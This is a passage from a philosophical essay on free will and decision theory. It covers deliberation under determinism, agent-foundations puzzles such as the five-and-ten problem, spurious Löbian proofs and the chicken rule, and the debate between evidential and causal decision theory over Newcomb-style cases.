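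Kapitan uses the example of a customer in an ice cream shop to show why both conditions are necessary. The customer would eat chocolate if she chose to, but she dislikes the taste and knows it gives her a rash, and she believes these facts will cause her not to choose it. Chocolate is therefore not an open option for her. While she is still deciding among the other 32 flavours, she remembers the local astrologer telling her it is already determined that she will not choose a certain flavour. She believes him but does not know which flavour he meant.

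On Taylor's view, she can no longer deliberate about the 32 flavours, because she does not believe that every one of those choices is undetermined. Kapitan finds this unreasonable. She is hungry, she will get a flavour only by choosing it, and she needs to deliberate to choose well. The astrologer's information does not help her rule out any flavour. Kapitan thinks the same is true if she is a determinist who believes that everything about her order is already settled.

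He suspects that Taylor's view seems convincing partly because of an ambiguity in the word "not". While Ruth is deliberating, she does not believe that earlier causes have settled that she will accept, and she does not believe that they have settled that she will decline. She could still consistently believe that they have settled it one way or the other, as long as she does not know which. But it is easy to confuse her lacking both beliefs with her believing that nothing has settled the matter.

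Kapitan also found a flaw in the claim that one cannot deliberate about what one already believes one will do. In his example, Mr Hawkins decides at ten in the morning to take his son bowling at three, and asks his secretary to remind him at 2.45. At 2.44 he has forgotten about it and starts wondering whether to play golf or go bowling. He has not given up his earlier decision, since he will readily accept the reminder a minute later. So he still believes he will go bowling, in the sense in which people believe things they are not thinking about, even while he deliberates about whether to go. Kapitan therefore requires only that a deliberator *presume* that she has no belief yet about which option she will take. He points out that this requirement would prevent an omniscient being from deliberating, because it would know that it had such a belief.

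Kapitan admits that his disagreement with Taylor may come down to a clash of intuitions that only experimental psychology could settle. His best evidence is that many determinists deliberate and deny that they contradict themselves in doing so. Van Inwagen could reply that they have not noticed the contradiction, but he would need to show that there is one. Hieronymi would object that Kapitan still asks for too much, citing the woman on the couch. If Hieronymi is right, a deliberator may need only Kapitan's first condition, that the act depends on her choice, which a determinist can also accept.

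### Spohn's two models of an act

In *Foundations of Decision Theory and Free Will*, Wolfgang Spohn reaches a similar conclusion from the exclusion thesis. Statisticians often represent causes with a diagram in which arrows run from each cause to its effects. In an observer's diagram of Ruth's decision, arrows run from her boredom, beliefs and wishes to her reply, and from her reply to her later life. Spohn argues that the diagram Ruth uses to decide should contain only the arrows that lead away from her reply. He relies on the standard theory of such diagrams, which derives causal relations from probabilities. If Ruth's model has no probabilities for her options, it cannot represent them as effects of anything. Her reply is therefore uncaused in her model, even though the observer's model includes its causes.

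Spohn considers the objection that this makes freedom look like ignorance. The observer has the whole diagram, and Ruth has the same diagram with some arrows deleted, so the observer's seems to be the true one. Spohn replies that observers cannot complete their diagram without the point of view of someone who is deciding. People try to act as they think they should, and often succeed. Psychologists therefore need an account of rational choice to explain what people do, much as physicists begin with frictionless motion and then add corrections. To work out what rational choice is, psychologists have to join the argument about how people ought to choose.

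He makes the same point about Laplace's demon, an imaginary being that knows the physical state of the world and all the laws of physics. The demon could predict the movement of every particle, but it could not predict whether someone would be happy tomorrow unless it had the concept of happiness. It also could not understand our discussions of what people ought to do unless it had its own view of what one ought to do.

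This is a good argument that psychology cannot do without norms, but it is less clear that it supports Spohn's claim that we speak the truth, from our own perspective, when we call our acts first causes. Kapitan's remark about the word "not" applies here too, since leaving the causes of Ruth's reply out of a diagram does not imply that there are none. Spohn's arguments support the more modest claim that Ruth can compare her options without knowing the causes of her reply.

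Spohn adds that he has explained only why people are free to do what they want. They may not be free to want what they want, because nobody simply chooses what to desire. Most compatibilists concentrate on this second problem. Some say, for instance, that a person is free if her desires respond to reasons, and others that she is free if she endorses the desires she acts on.

### A decision as the output of a procedure

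*Agent foundations* is a field that uses logic, probability and computer science to study what it is to be an agent, especially one that is part of the world it reasons about. Several writers in this field think a single perspective is enough to explain freedom. They hold that a decision is the output of a procedure that weighs options, and that the agent is that procedure, so if the procedure determines the act, the agent determines it.

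Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Ultimate Source*, imagines a man who hesitates in front of a burning orphanage, then runs in and rescues a toddler. His parents taught him to help others, and without that upbringing he would have stayed outside. Some philosophers would say that he was not the ultimate source of his decision and so was not free. Yudkowsky answers that an event has many causes and no single true one. For example, any large asteroid could have prevented John F. Kennedy's assassination by landing on Lee Harvey Oswald. It is therefore consistent to say that both the man's upbringing and his decision caused him to run in.

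Yudkowsky also argues that the man's present state *screens off* his upbringing from his act, meaning that once one knows his present state, his upbringing gives no further information about what he will do:

P(runs in | present state, upbringing) = P(runs in | present state).

If the man had had a different childhood but ended up with exactly the same brain, he would have done the same thing. This explains how the past can determine an act through the agent, but it does not distinguish agents from other links in a causal chain. The last domino in a row also screens off the earlier ones from whatever it knocks over. Yudkowsky gives a better reason to credit the man with the decision. The writers whose comic books he read as a child may have helped to make him brave, but it was he, not they, who considered this fire and agonised over what to do about it.

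Yudkowsky thinks that people look for an ultimate source of their choices partly because no single motive seems to determine a choice. The man's empathy did not force him into the building, since he would have ignored it if he had needed to prevent a nuclear war next door. He may therefore conclude that something beyond all his motives made the choice. Yudkowsky compares this to arguing that since no single neuron controls a person's choice, all the neurons together do not either. To be the ultimate source of his choices, the man would have had to write his own life without being influenced by it, and Yudkowsky does not see how even a time machine would make that possible.

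Yudkowsky suggests that people feel free when they believe they could carry out any of several acts, do not yet know which they will choose, and are judging the consequences by their own emotions and morals. This feeling is usually accurate, even in a deterministic world. One reader objected that nobody had ever doubted that people have this sort of control. The objection is fair, and a definition will not persuade someone who thinks, like Carneades, that people need more than this to be responsible for their acts. But Yudkowsky gives a plausible account of the experience that makes people believe in freedom, and that experience is not evidence that their choices have no causes.

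### Whether a choice is only a discovery

If the output of Ruth's procedure is already fixed, one might say that she doesn't make a choice, and that running through her reasons only shows her what she was always going to do.

Vladimir Nesov, another writer on agent foundations, has replied to this objection. Suppose someone uploads a person to a data centre, where she makes a decision while running as a program. The program is fixed, but running it still involves her thinking and choosing in the ordinary way. An outsider could know the result in advance only by getting her decision procedure right. If she had been disposed to decide differently, a correct prediction would have been different too. Nesov concludes that the prediction depends on the decision, even though the predictor makes it earlier.

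"Discovery" is therefore a misleading word. Someone who opens a sealed letter discovers its contents, which would have been the same if she had left it closed. Ruth does find out on Friday what she will reply, but she would have no reply to find out about if she had not decided. The objector is right that a description of her atoms includes no decisions, but it doesn't include jobs or cities either, and those still exist.

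Jessica Taylor, who also works on agent foundations, has asked what determinism would look like to an agent who can observe, calculate and act. Such an agent cannot treat "I will do A" as a law of nature, because she can make it false by doing something else. The same goes for "I will do whatever this formula predicts", if she can work out the prediction before she acts. Readers pointed out that determinism does not imply that anyone knows the formula, and Taylor claims to have refuted only a naive version of determinism. She thinks physical laws must be defined by what an agent could do to test them. For example, an agent could strike a match to test the claim that it will light when struck.

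Taylor then considers an agent who suspects that she is a program running on a certain computer. She would be wrong if she ever did something that the computer did not do. She cannot arrange this by calculating the computer's next action and doing the opposite, because to find out what it does at step 1,000, she has to run its program for 1,000 steps, and by then step 1,000 has passed. A faster machine might calculate the answer and send it to her in time, but she would take its message into account, so the machine would have to calculate her response to the message before it could determine what the message should be. Taylor concludes that if freedom and determinism are compatible, it is because of limits on what an agent can know about herself.

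This grounds Kapitan's epistemic openness in how a reasoner works, at least when she can predict herself only by running through every step. Ruth can still think she is 90% likely to accept, since she can base that estimate on her record without simulating her own brain.

### Two identical programs

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that more can be up to an agent than compatibilists usually suppose. In his example, someone makes a perfect copy on Monday of a deterministic program whose only goal is to get money for itself. The two programs are far apart, and on Friday they receive exactly the same inputs. Each can send $1,000,000 to the other or take $1,000 for itself. Neither can affect what the other does, but they must make the same choice.

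| | Copy sends | Copy takes |
|---|---|---|
| Program sends | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Program takes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

As in the Newcomb problem, the causal rule favours taking the extra $1,000, because doing so leaves the program $1,000 better off whatever the copy does. But the copy will do whatever the program does, so the program can only end up with $1,000,000 or $1,000. Carlsmith thinks it would be crazy not to send.

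Carlsmith says that in a sense each program controls what the other one does. If the program wants a message to appear on the copy's whiteboard, it only has to write the message on its own whiteboard. It also has a kind of control over the past. On Monday there was already a fact about what the program would do when it received Friday's inputs. If it sends the money on Friday, that fact was always that it would send it. Carlsmith does not mean that the program can change the past the way someone can change the contents of a fridge from milk to juice. But in a deterministic world nobody can change the future in that sense either, and compatibilists still say that people control some of it.

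Someone can accept that the program's choice is up to it and still reject this extension. Control normally runs in one direction, as when a thermostat controls the heating, but each of Carlsmith's programs is supposed to control the other. Chrysippus's patient affects his recovery by calling the doctor, whereas the program does nothing to its copy. Carlsmith acknowledges that this is strange. His case does show that a fixed output does not prevent a sensible choice, because whichever rule is right, the program has to compare sending with taking to produce its output.

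### The five-and-ten problem

It is difficult to say exactly how a deterministic program should compare its options. If it is going to send the money, it still has to work out what would happen if it took the $1,000, which it is not going to do. In a discussion of the forum post *On decision-prediction fixed points*, one participant claimed that an agent with exact knowledge of her own behaviour could not consider alternatives at all. Another replied that he can know exactly what a noughts-and-crosses program will do and still ask what would happen if it moved elsewhere.

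People easily evaluate options they know they won't take, but it is hard to write down a rule for doing so. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates the difficulty with the *five-and-ten problem*, in which an agent can take either a $5 note or a $10 note and wants as much money as possible. If the agent is certain that it will take the $5, it assigns a probability of 0 to taking the $10. The usual formula for the expected value of taking the $10 then divides by zero.

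One might try to avoid this by using proofs in place of probabilities. The forum post *What a reduction of “could” could look like* sets up the idea with two deterministic programs, an agent that outputs an action and a world that runs the agent and outputs a utility. In Demski and Garrabrant's version, the world program pays $10 if the agent's output is 10 and $5 if it is 5. The agent has the code of both programs, and it does the following:

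1. It spends a long time looking for proofs of statements of the form "if I take $5, I get x, and if I take $10, I get y", where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10.
2. If it finds a proof of such a statement in which x is greater than y, it takes the $5.
3. Otherwise it takes the $10.

If the agent searches for a proof for long enough, it always takes the $5, even though one would expect it to find no proof that $5 is better and to take the $10.

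In standard logic, "if A, then B" is false only when A is true and B is false, so it is true whenever A is false, whether or not B is true. If the agent takes the $5, the statement "if I take $10, I get $0" is therefore true because the agent does not take the $10.

Let P be the statement "if I take $5, I get $5, and if I take $10, I get $0". One can reason about P as follows:

1. Suppose that there is a proof of P.
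2. The agent searches for long enough to find a proof that $5 is better, so it takes the $5.
3. The world program then pays $5, so the first half of P is true.
4. The agent does not take the $10, so the second half of P is true as well.
5. Therefore, if there is a proof of P, then P is true.

So far this shows only what would follow if there were a proof. Normally, that would give us no reason to think that there is one. But the agent has the code of both programs, so it can go through the same five steps and prove the statement in step 5. The logician Martin Löb showed in 1955 that in the formal systems mathematicians use for arithmetic, any system that can prove "if there is a proof of P, then P is true" can also prove P. In symbols, where □ means "there is a proof that",

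□(□P → P) → □P.

Löb's theorem therefore implies that there is a proof of P. The agent finds it and takes the $5. Demski and Garrabrant call this a *spurious proof*. The proof is valid, but P is true only because the agent acts on the proof. More thinking would not help the agent, because the statement it relies on is true. The post *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* credits Benja Fallenstein with first noticing that such proofs cause trouble for programs of this kind.

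A critic in *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* suspects that the argument relies on an ambiguity. "The agent proves P" can mean that a proof exists or that the agent's own search finds one, and a search that stops too early might miss an existing proof. The argument needs the search to be long enough for step 2 to hold. But Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb’s Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, proved a version of Löb's theorem for reasoners with limited memory and speed, so limiting the search is not enough to remove the problem.

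The example may also seem rigged, because the agent takes the $10 only if it fails to find a certain proof. Demski and Garrabrant therefore consider an agent that looks for any proof of what each action leads to, starting with the shortest, and takes the better action. This agent takes the $10, since it is very easy to prove from the world's code that $5 leads to $5 and $10 leads to $10. But if someone rewrites that code to do the same thing in a much more complicated way, this proof gets longer while the spurious one barely lengthens, and the agent may find the spurious proof first.

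Making the agent less certain does not necessarily help. An agent that is only 95% sure it faces this problem can make the same mistake within that 95%. Demski and Garrabrant also describe a robot that is nearly certain to turn left, and could turn right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It expects turning right to go badly, because it would be malfunctioning if it did. A robot that always turns left for this reason has learned nothing about what is on the right.

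### Doing what one has proved one will not do

Nesov proposed a repair that programmers call "playing chicken with the universe". Before the agent compares its actions, it checks each one to see whether it can prove that it won't take it. If it finds such a proof, it takes that action at once.

This seemingly perverse rule is meant to ensure that the agent never has to follow it. Suppose the agent could prove that it would not take the $10. The rule would then make it take the $10, so the proof would have led to a false conclusion. If the agent's proof system is reliable, that cannot happen, so no such proof exists.

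The rule also removes the spurious proof. The agent can prove from the world's code that if it takes the $10, it gets $10. If it could also prove that taking the $10 leads to $0, it could combine the two proofs to show that it will not take the $10, since it cannot get both amounts. There is no proof that it will not take the $10, so there is no proof that taking it leads to $0. The agent is left with the two correct statements and takes the $10. *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* applies the rule to a Newcomb problem in which the world program fills the opaque box by running the agent's own code. There the agent can prove that taking one box leads to $1,000,000 and taking both leads to $1,000.

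With this rule, the dispute over option-credences comes up again in a precise form. The agent can compare its actions because it cannot prove in advance that it will not take a given action. This is close to Kapitan's epistemic openness and to the weak thesis that a deliberator is not certain which option she will take. Here, though, the options stay open because the agent would take any action it proved it would not take. If its proof system were unreliable and proved that it would never do something disastrous, the agent would do it.

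Another drawback is that the agent in this model needs a *halting oracle*, an imaginary device that can tell whether any given program will ever stop. It needs one because no search of limited length can establish that a proof does not exist. Other versions avoid the oracle by limiting the length of the proofs.

The rule can also distort the comparison it is meant to protect. Suppose an agent can take either a sure $5 or an envelope that contains $10 unless there is a proof that the agent will not take it, in which case the envelope is empty. There is no such proof, so the agent should take the envelope. But an agent that follows the rule may take the $5, because it reasons that it would take the envelope only because it had proved that it would not, and then the envelope would be empty.

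For agents that use probabilities, *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes a similar repair, called *epsilon-exploration*. The agent takes every action with some small probability, so it never has to divide by zero and can learn from experience what each action leads to. Demski and Garrabrant say a good way to do this is to make the agent do something else whenever it becomes too sure of what it will do. The agent must not be able to predict these occasions, or it could treat them as special and learn nothing from them about its ordinary choices.

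Even then, the experience can mislead the agent. Demski and Garrabrant imagine such an agent applying for a job as a security guard. The interviewer can read its code and wants someone who would not steal. A theft the agent commits at random may go well, because the interviewer could not have foreseen it or may not think a single lapse worth punishing. If the agent concludes that stealing pays and makes a habit of it, the interviewer will see this in the code and not hire the agent.

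A person in the same position takes the $10. Demski and Garrabrant observe that even if she thinks she would have to be blind to take the $5, she still sees that she would end up with less money. Her certainty about what she will do does her no harm, which supports Hieronymi's view that one can be certain of a choice and still make it. The program goes wrong because it works out the result of its other action using a kind of "if" statement that counts as true whenever that action does not happen.

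Spohn's model suggests that the agent could more simply delete every arrow that leads to its own act. It could then compare the $5 note with the $10 note without interference from what it knows about its code. Demski and Garrabrant note that the problem looks easy from the outside for a similar reason, since anyone who describes it has already separated the agent from the rest of the world. But in Carlsmith's case, two programs run the same code. If one deletes the arrows that lead to its own act but keeps those that lead to its copy's, it will treat the copy's choice as independent of its own and take the $1,000.

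## Whether an act counts as evidence of things it does not cause

Carlsmith's two programs must make the same choice, although neither affects the other. Philosophers disagree about what such a program should do, so they often test the two decision rules on medical examples, where the right answer seems more obvious. *Egan and Agents* quotes one that Huw Price gave in 1991. Doctors discover that a hidden bodily state makes people eat chocolate and later gives them a migraine, and that the chocolate itself does not cause the migraine. Price thought this was good news for a chocolate lover with migraines, because they now have no reason to give up chocolate.

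### Chocolate and migraine

Suppose that Coco is 80% likely to be in the hidden state if he eats chocolate and 20% likely to be in it if he abstains. The state always leads to a migraine, and nothing else does. A migraine costs him 100 and chocolate is worth 10. The evidential values are

V(eat) = 10 − 0.8 × 100 = −70

V(abstain) = −0.2 × 100 = −20.

For the causal values, let p be Coco's credence that he is in the state. Then

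U(eat) = 10 − 100p

U(abstain) = −100p.

Eating is better by 10 whatever p is, because Coco either is already in the state or isn't. Under the evidential rule he should abstain. That seems wrong, because he would miss out on the chocolate and be just as likely to get a migraine. David Lewis called this a "useless policy of managing the news".

*Egan and Agents* looks for the mistake in how the evidential rule compares the two acts. Eating would make Coco confident that he is in the state, and abstaining would make him confident that he is not. To compare the acts, he has to rely on what both would indicate, and one of them is bound to mislead him. By contrast, it is reasonable to rely on a sore throat as evidence of a cold, because sore throats without colds are rare enough. The paper proposes that an agent who can see in advance that one act would mislead him should calculate as if the two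 conditional credences were equal. Eating then comes out 10 better.

The paper does not simply adopt the causal rule, because of cases like Egan's Murder Lesion. In another of Egan's examples, Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He is fairly sure he is not one, but he thinks only a psychopath would press the button. Under the causal rule, he should press it if he uses his present credences. Under the evidential rule, he should take into account that pressing it would be evidence that he is a psychopath.

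The paper acknowledges that its test borrows something from causal decision theory, and a committed evidentialist could refuse to use it. If Coco's credences really are 0.8 and 0.2, he cannot work out which act would mislead him just from knowing that one of them would. Other philosophers have argued that Coco does not need to pretend, because if he knows himself well enough, his real credences will be equal.

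### The tickle defence

The hidden state presumably makes people eat chocolate by making them want it. If so, Coco can learn about the state by noticing whether he has a craving. Suppose that 800 people like him divide as follows:

| | Number of people | Number in the hidden state | Share in the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Craving, eats | 360 | 315 | 87.5% |
| Craving, abstains | 40 | 35 | 87.5% |
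| No craving, eats | 40 | 5 | 12.5% |
| No craving, abstains | 360 | 45 | 12.5% |

Of the 400 people who eat, 320 (80%) are in the state, and of the 400 who abstain, 80 (20%) are, as in the original figures. But among people with a craving, those who eat are no more likely to be in the state than those who abstain, so the craving screens off the act from the state. If Coco notices a craving, the evidential values are 10 − 87.5 = −77.5 for eating and −87.5 for abstaining. If he has no craving but would still enjoy the chocolate, they are −2.5 and −12.5. Eating is 10 better in both cases, as it is under the causal rule.

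The *tickle defence* of evidential decision theory takes its name from a version of the Newcomb problem in which the agent feels a tickle in her little finger whenever the predictor has put the million in the box. Once she has checked for the tickle, her choice gives her no further evidence about the money.

People do not always feel a tickle, but the American philosopher Ellery Eells thought that a rational agent always has something that does the same job. He assumed that a hidden cause can influence what a rational person does only by influencing her beliefs and desires. Khan sets out his reasoning for a gene that causes both lung cancer and a taste for cigarettes. Let T describe all of the agent's relevant beliefs and desires, C be her having the gene, and A be her smoking. If the gene affects her choice only through T, then

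P(A | T and C) = P(A | T and not-C).

Independence is symmetric, so once she knows T, smoking gives her no further information about whether she has the gene. Eells called T a *metatickle*.

Lewis replied that this shows only that a fully rational agent cannot face a Newcomb problem. A partly rational agent might not know how strong her desires are until she acts, or something other than her beliefs and desires might influence her choice. Lewis held that decision theory should be able to guide her too. In *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, Huttegger (2023) answers that one should compare the best versions of the two rules, and that nobody can follow either rule without access to their own credences and utilities.

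The defence can also fail for an agent who knows herself well. Stern's *The Chances of Choices* describes a predictor who considers both the agent's inclination and whether she will follow it. The agent can notice her inclination to take one box, but she does not yet know whether she will follow through, so her act still gives her evidence about the prediction. Similarly, the hidden state might weaken Coco's self-control as well as giving him a craving. Eating would then be a bad sign even after he had noticed the craving.

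### How deliberation could remove the correlation

Eells assumed that the agent knows her final beliefs and desires. Brian Skyrms asked how she would come to know them by deliberating, and found that an evidential deliberator could get stuck.

The chocolate figures can illustrate his point. Call the difference between Coco's two conditional credences the gap. It starts at 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and

V(eat) − V(abstain) = 10 − 100 × gap.

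Skyrms assumed that the gap shrinks to zero as the agent becomes certain of what she will do. At first, abstaining looks 50 better to Coco, so he becomes more confident that he will abstain, and the gap narrows. When the gap reaches 0.1, the two acts look equally good and his confidence stops rising. If he became any surer that he would abstain, eating would look better and he would lean back towards it. He ends up almost sure that he will abstain, whereas the causal rule plainly favours eating.

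Huttegger keeps Skyrms's idea that an agent leans towards whatever looks better, but changes the assumption about the gap. In his model it closes as the agent learns about her own attitudes, even if she is still undecided between the acts:

| Gap | Eating compared with abstaining |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | 50 worse |
| 0.3 | 20 worse |
| 0.1 | equally good |
| 0 | 10 better |

Coco may lean towards abstaining at first, but he does not stop deliberating when the two acts look equally good, because he can still learn more about why he is drawn to one or the other. Once the gap is below 0.1, he starts leaning towards eating and ends up certain that he will eat. Huttegger shows that, for the same reason, an evidential deliberator in the Newcomb problem ends up certain that she will take both boxes.

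The sums of money in the Newcomb problem make this harder to achieve. Taking one box has the higher evidential value whenever $1,000,000 × gap is more than $1,000, so the gap has to fall below 0.001 before the evidential rule favors taking both boxes. Under that rule, an agent who thinks the predictor knows even slightly more about her than she can find out by deliberating should still take one box.

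Huttegger accepts that the gap does not always close. His result applies to agents who expect to act with *integrity*, by which he means that their choice depends only on their credences, their utilities and a decision rule they accept. Someone who thinks hidden factors also influence her is partly an observer of her own choice, and Huttegger considers this an uncomfortable position under either rule. She can follow the causal rule and choose correctly, but she will not believe that her reasons fully determine what she does.

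Khan found another limit by applying the model to Tereza's choice between Damascus and Aleppo, in the version where fleeing lowers utility by 1 and surviving adds 10. Tereza has one credence that Death is in Aleppo if she stays and another that he is there if she flees. If both move towards their average, the outcome depends on whether their sum is more or less than 0.9. When Death is right 90% of the time in both cities, the sum is 0.1 + 0.9 = 1, so she ends up certain that she will stay. A causal deliberator with the same information stops at a credence of about 0.44 in fleeing. If the two conditional credences converged in some other way, the two deliberators could end up closer together, but Khan shows that they would reach the same answer only if the credences followed a very particular path. The tickle defence can therefore make the rules agree about Coco, but not in general.

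### Treating an act as an intervention

Suppose doctors toss a coin to decide who eats chocolate, and everyone complies. The hidden state no longer affects who eats. Half of the 800 people in the earlier table are in the state, so about half of those who eat and half of those who don't will be in it, and eating will not be evidence of the state. Setting a variable from outside, so that its usual causes no longer affect it, is called an *intervention*.

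Christopher Meek and Clark Glymour proposed in 1994 that agents should think of their own options as interventions. In a causal diagram, Coco would delete the arrow that leads from the hidden state through his craving to his eating, as in Spohn's model. His evidential values become 10 − 50 = −40 for eating and −50 for abstaining, so he should eat. As Stern explains, the proposal relies on the *Causal Markov Condition*, the principle that two variables are independent unless one causes the other, they have a common cause, or they both cause something already known. An intervention has no causes within the diagram, so it should be independent of everything it does not affect.

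One difficulty is that someone in a Newcomb problem has good reason to think she is not intervening, because the predictor is usually right about people and she has no evidence that she is an exception. Defenders of the proposal reply that a choice is genuine only if it is independent of the other factors in the diagram, and that standards of rational choice apply only to genuine choices. They conclude that she should assume she is intervening when she decides what to do, even if she doubts it.

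Stern thinks that treating acts as interventions does not guarantee causal reasoning. In one example, a reliable oracle tells a pregnant woman that her baby will be underweight. Among underweight babies, those whose mothers smoked do better on average, because low weight in the others is often caused by a dangerous genetic condition. Stern asks whether the woman should start smoking, which she would find slightly unpleasant.

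Suppose that 10% of babies have the condition. Every baby with the condition is underweight, as is every baby whose mother smokes, along with 5% of the rest. If she smokes, the oracle's news that her baby will be underweight is no evidence of the condition, so its chance remains 10%. If she does not smoke, the news is evidence of the condition, and its chance rises to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05), or about 69%. Under the evidential rule she should smoke, even though smoking cannot prevent the condition. Treating smoking as an intervention does not change this, because she already knows that her baby will be underweight, which both smoking and the condition can cause.

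Stern also objects that the Causal Markov Condition is more plausible for objective chances than for credences. Someone who does not know whether a coin is biased should become more confident of heads on the second toss after seeing heads on the first, even though neither toss affects the other. An agent may likewise be unsure how the world is arranged, and her intervention may give her information about it.

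Stern goes further than Meek and Glymour and suggests that, just before an agent makes a genuine choice, the chances must not favour any option over another. If Coco had an even chance of eating whether or not he was in the hidden state, his eating would not be evidence of the state. Stern does not claim to have shown that genuine choices are like this, and he knows that philosophers will object that upbringing, genes and character incline people one way or another. His condition would also avoid the evidential rule's bad advice only by denying that Coco, whom the state makes more likely to eat, is making a genuine choice.

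### Whether a Newcomb problem is a decision at all

Richard Jeffrey came to a similar view. He first tried to reconcile evidential decision theory with taking both boxes by requiring that a choice be ratifiable, meaning that it still looks best once the agent has decided on it. In the Newcomb problem, only taking both boxes is ratifiable, because it looks $1,000 better whichever act the agent has decided on. But this reasoning assumes that once she knows what she has decided, what she actually does gives her no further information about the box's contents. Joyce argued that arguments of this kind are valid only if one already assumes causal decision theory.

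Jeffrey later lost confidence in ratification and concluded that Newcomb problems are not decisions. He thought someone facing one has so much evidence connecting her act with the state of the world that she cannot see her choice as a cause of what happens, and so cannot see herself as choosing freely. On this view, Coco is waiting to see whether he shows a symptom, rather than deciding whether to have chocolate.

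Joyce replied that an agent has evidential autonomy, meaning that she need not base her beliefs about her own act on earlier evidence. He concluded that she is free to choose, and that Newcomb problems are therefore real decisions that count against the evidential rule.

For this reply to work, Joyce has to distinguish two inferences Coco might make. The first is that he will probably eat, because people in his condition usually do. Coco can set this aside, since whether he eats is up to him. The second is that if he eats, he is probably in the hidden state. Coco must keep this inference, which means he can decide freely to eat and still expect a migraine. Otherwise the evidential rule would no longer tell him to abstain, and Joyce would have no objection to the rule.

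Jeffrey is right about some cases, such as one in which the state would move Coco's hand to the chocolate whatever he thought, leaving him nothing to decide. But as compatibilists point out, a choice can have causes and still be the agent's own. A state that makes Coco want chocolate leaves him to decide whether to eat it, and a predictor who is right 90% of the time may be good at judging how people will reason.

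### Price's reconciliation

Price doubts that Coco is entitled to the credences of 0.8 and 0.2. In *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence* (2011), he develops a general way to reconcile the two rules, starting from an inconsistency he finds in Lewis.

Under Lewis's Principal Principle, a person's credences should match the chances she knows. Lewis made an exception for anyone with direct information about how a chance event will turn out, such as a view of it in a crystal ball. Price argues that this exception conflicts with causal decision theory when the information depends on what the agent does. Suppose Ruth can bet that a fair coin will land heads, winning $1 if it does and losing $2 if it doesn't. A crystal ball that has never been wrong shows that the coin will land heads if she bets. Under Lewis's exception, she should be almost certain of winning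 if she bets. But her bet does not affect the coin, which still has an even chance of landing heads, so the bet's expected value under causal decision theory is 0.5 × $1 − 0.5 × $2 = −$0.50.

Ned Hall had suggested removing the exception by counting the crystal ball as evidence about the chances themselves. The chances would then be peculiar. Price makes the same move for causation. He thinks it is part of the nature of causation that an agent's causal beliefs constrain the conditional credences she uses in the evidential rule. So if a choice remains good evidence of an earlier event for the person making it, causation in that situation is peculiar too. Price would therefore take one box in the most supernatural versions of the Newcomb problem, such as one in which Satan fills the box and is right 99% of the time. In realistic cases he sides with causal decision theorists and thinks evidentialists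 should too.

Price expects critics to say that he has only changed the meaning of "causation", and that relabelling an irrational act cannot make it rational. His proposal does more than redefine the word, because it offers an explanation of why people care about causes when they act. But anyone who thinks Satan has already filled the box will still ask how leaving $1,000 behind could help, and calling the connection causal does not explain how it works.

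### Ahmed's case for evidential reasoning

The philosopher Arif Ahmed defends the evidential rule without redefining causation. Evidentialists, in Khan's summary of this position, agree that the agent cannot affect what is in the box but deny that causation matters to practical rationality. Lewis answered the common argument that one-boxers end up richer by saying that the predictor rewards people for being irrational. He thought neither side could persuade the other.

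Ahmed tried to break the deadlock with an example that needs no predictor. An agent must choose one of two bets on the proposition that the distant past was such as to make her take the second bet:

| | The proposition is true | The proposition is false |
|---|---|---|
| Take the first bet | wins $10 | loses $1 |
| Take the second bet | wins $1 | loses $10 |

She cannot affect the distant past, and the first bet is $9 better whatever the past was like, so the causal rule favours it. But if she is sure that determinism is true, she knows that taking the first bet would mean the proposition is false and she loses $1, while taking the second would mean it is true and she wins $1. Ahmed concludes that she should take the second bet.

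This case is harder to dismiss than Coco's, because self-knowledge cannot screen off the agent's act from a proposition about what she was caused to do. A defender of the causal rule could say, as Carlsmith does, that the past depends in some sense on the agent's choice, but would then have to explain why the contents of the predictor's box do not. The defender could instead object that the table includes outcomes the agent knows to be impossible, such as taking the first bet and winning $10. That objection does not apply to the usual Newcomb problem, where the predictor is sometimes wrong and taking both boxes can yield $1,001,000. Someone could therefore agree with Ahmed about the bets and still take both boxes.

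### When to take one box and when to take two

Ahmed thought that no real person would ever face Newcomb's problem, even with a predictor who is right only 90% of the time. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, disagrees, because the two rules already conflict when the predictor is slightly better than chance, so ordinary statistical patterns in how people choose would be enough to create the problem. *Real-world implementation of Newcomb’s thought experiment, using mouse-tracking techniques* reports that participants' computer mouse movements correctly predicted their decisions 73% of the time.

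Besides accurate prediction, Neal requires that participants have plenty of time to think after someone has filled the boxes, since earlier thinking might affect the prediction. The mouse-tracking result is therefore less useful than it first appears, because a prediction based on someone's movements while she is making up her mind comes too late. Neal also requires that nothing a participant knows about herself, including any inclination she notices while deliberating, should change her estimate of how likely the predictor is to be right about her. In such a case, the tickle defence does not apply and the two rules really disagree.

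Neal argues that it is rational to take both boxes in these realistic cases. Once we know that the predictor used only facts such as a participant's age and education, the correlation is no longer mysterious, and it is easier to see that leaving $1,000 behind achieves nothing.

A predictor who is almost never wrong is a different matter. Neal thinks that such accuracy would be possible only if the predictor simulated the participant's thoughts in detail. If consciousness depends only on how a system functions, the simulated person would be conscious too, and the participant could not tell whether she was the real person or the simulation. If she is the simulation, her choice *causes* the predictor to fill the box or leave it empty. Suppose she thinks that she is the simulation with probability s, and that she cares about what the real person receives. Taking one box rather than two then has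 an expected benefit of

s × $1,000,000 − (1 − s) × $1,000,

which is positive if s is more than about 0.001. Both rules therefore favour taking one box. If the simulations are unreliable and the predictor runs several, Neal shows that she may do best to choose at random.

Price and Neal both recommend one box in extraordinary cases and two in realistic ones, but Neal relies only on causation in the ordinary sense. His argument depends on a contested view of consciousness, and one might object that a participant who could be a simulation run to make the prediction is no longer facing Newcomb's problem. The argument also does not help with Carlsmith's programs, because neither is run as a prediction that determines what the other receives. Under the causal rule, each should still take the $1,000.

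### Cold water and voting

Whether or not they should, people sometimes choose acts for what they indicate. In *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies*, Quattrone and Tversky (1984) asked 38 undergraduates to hold a forearm in cold water, exercise, and then put the arm in the water again. According to the Stanford University News Service, the students thought the experiment was about how rapid changes in temperature affect heart rate after exercise. Before the second immersion, some were told that people with a long life expectancy can tolerate more cold after exercise, and others were told that such people can tolerate less. The students' tolerance shifted in the direction they had been told was a sign of a long life.

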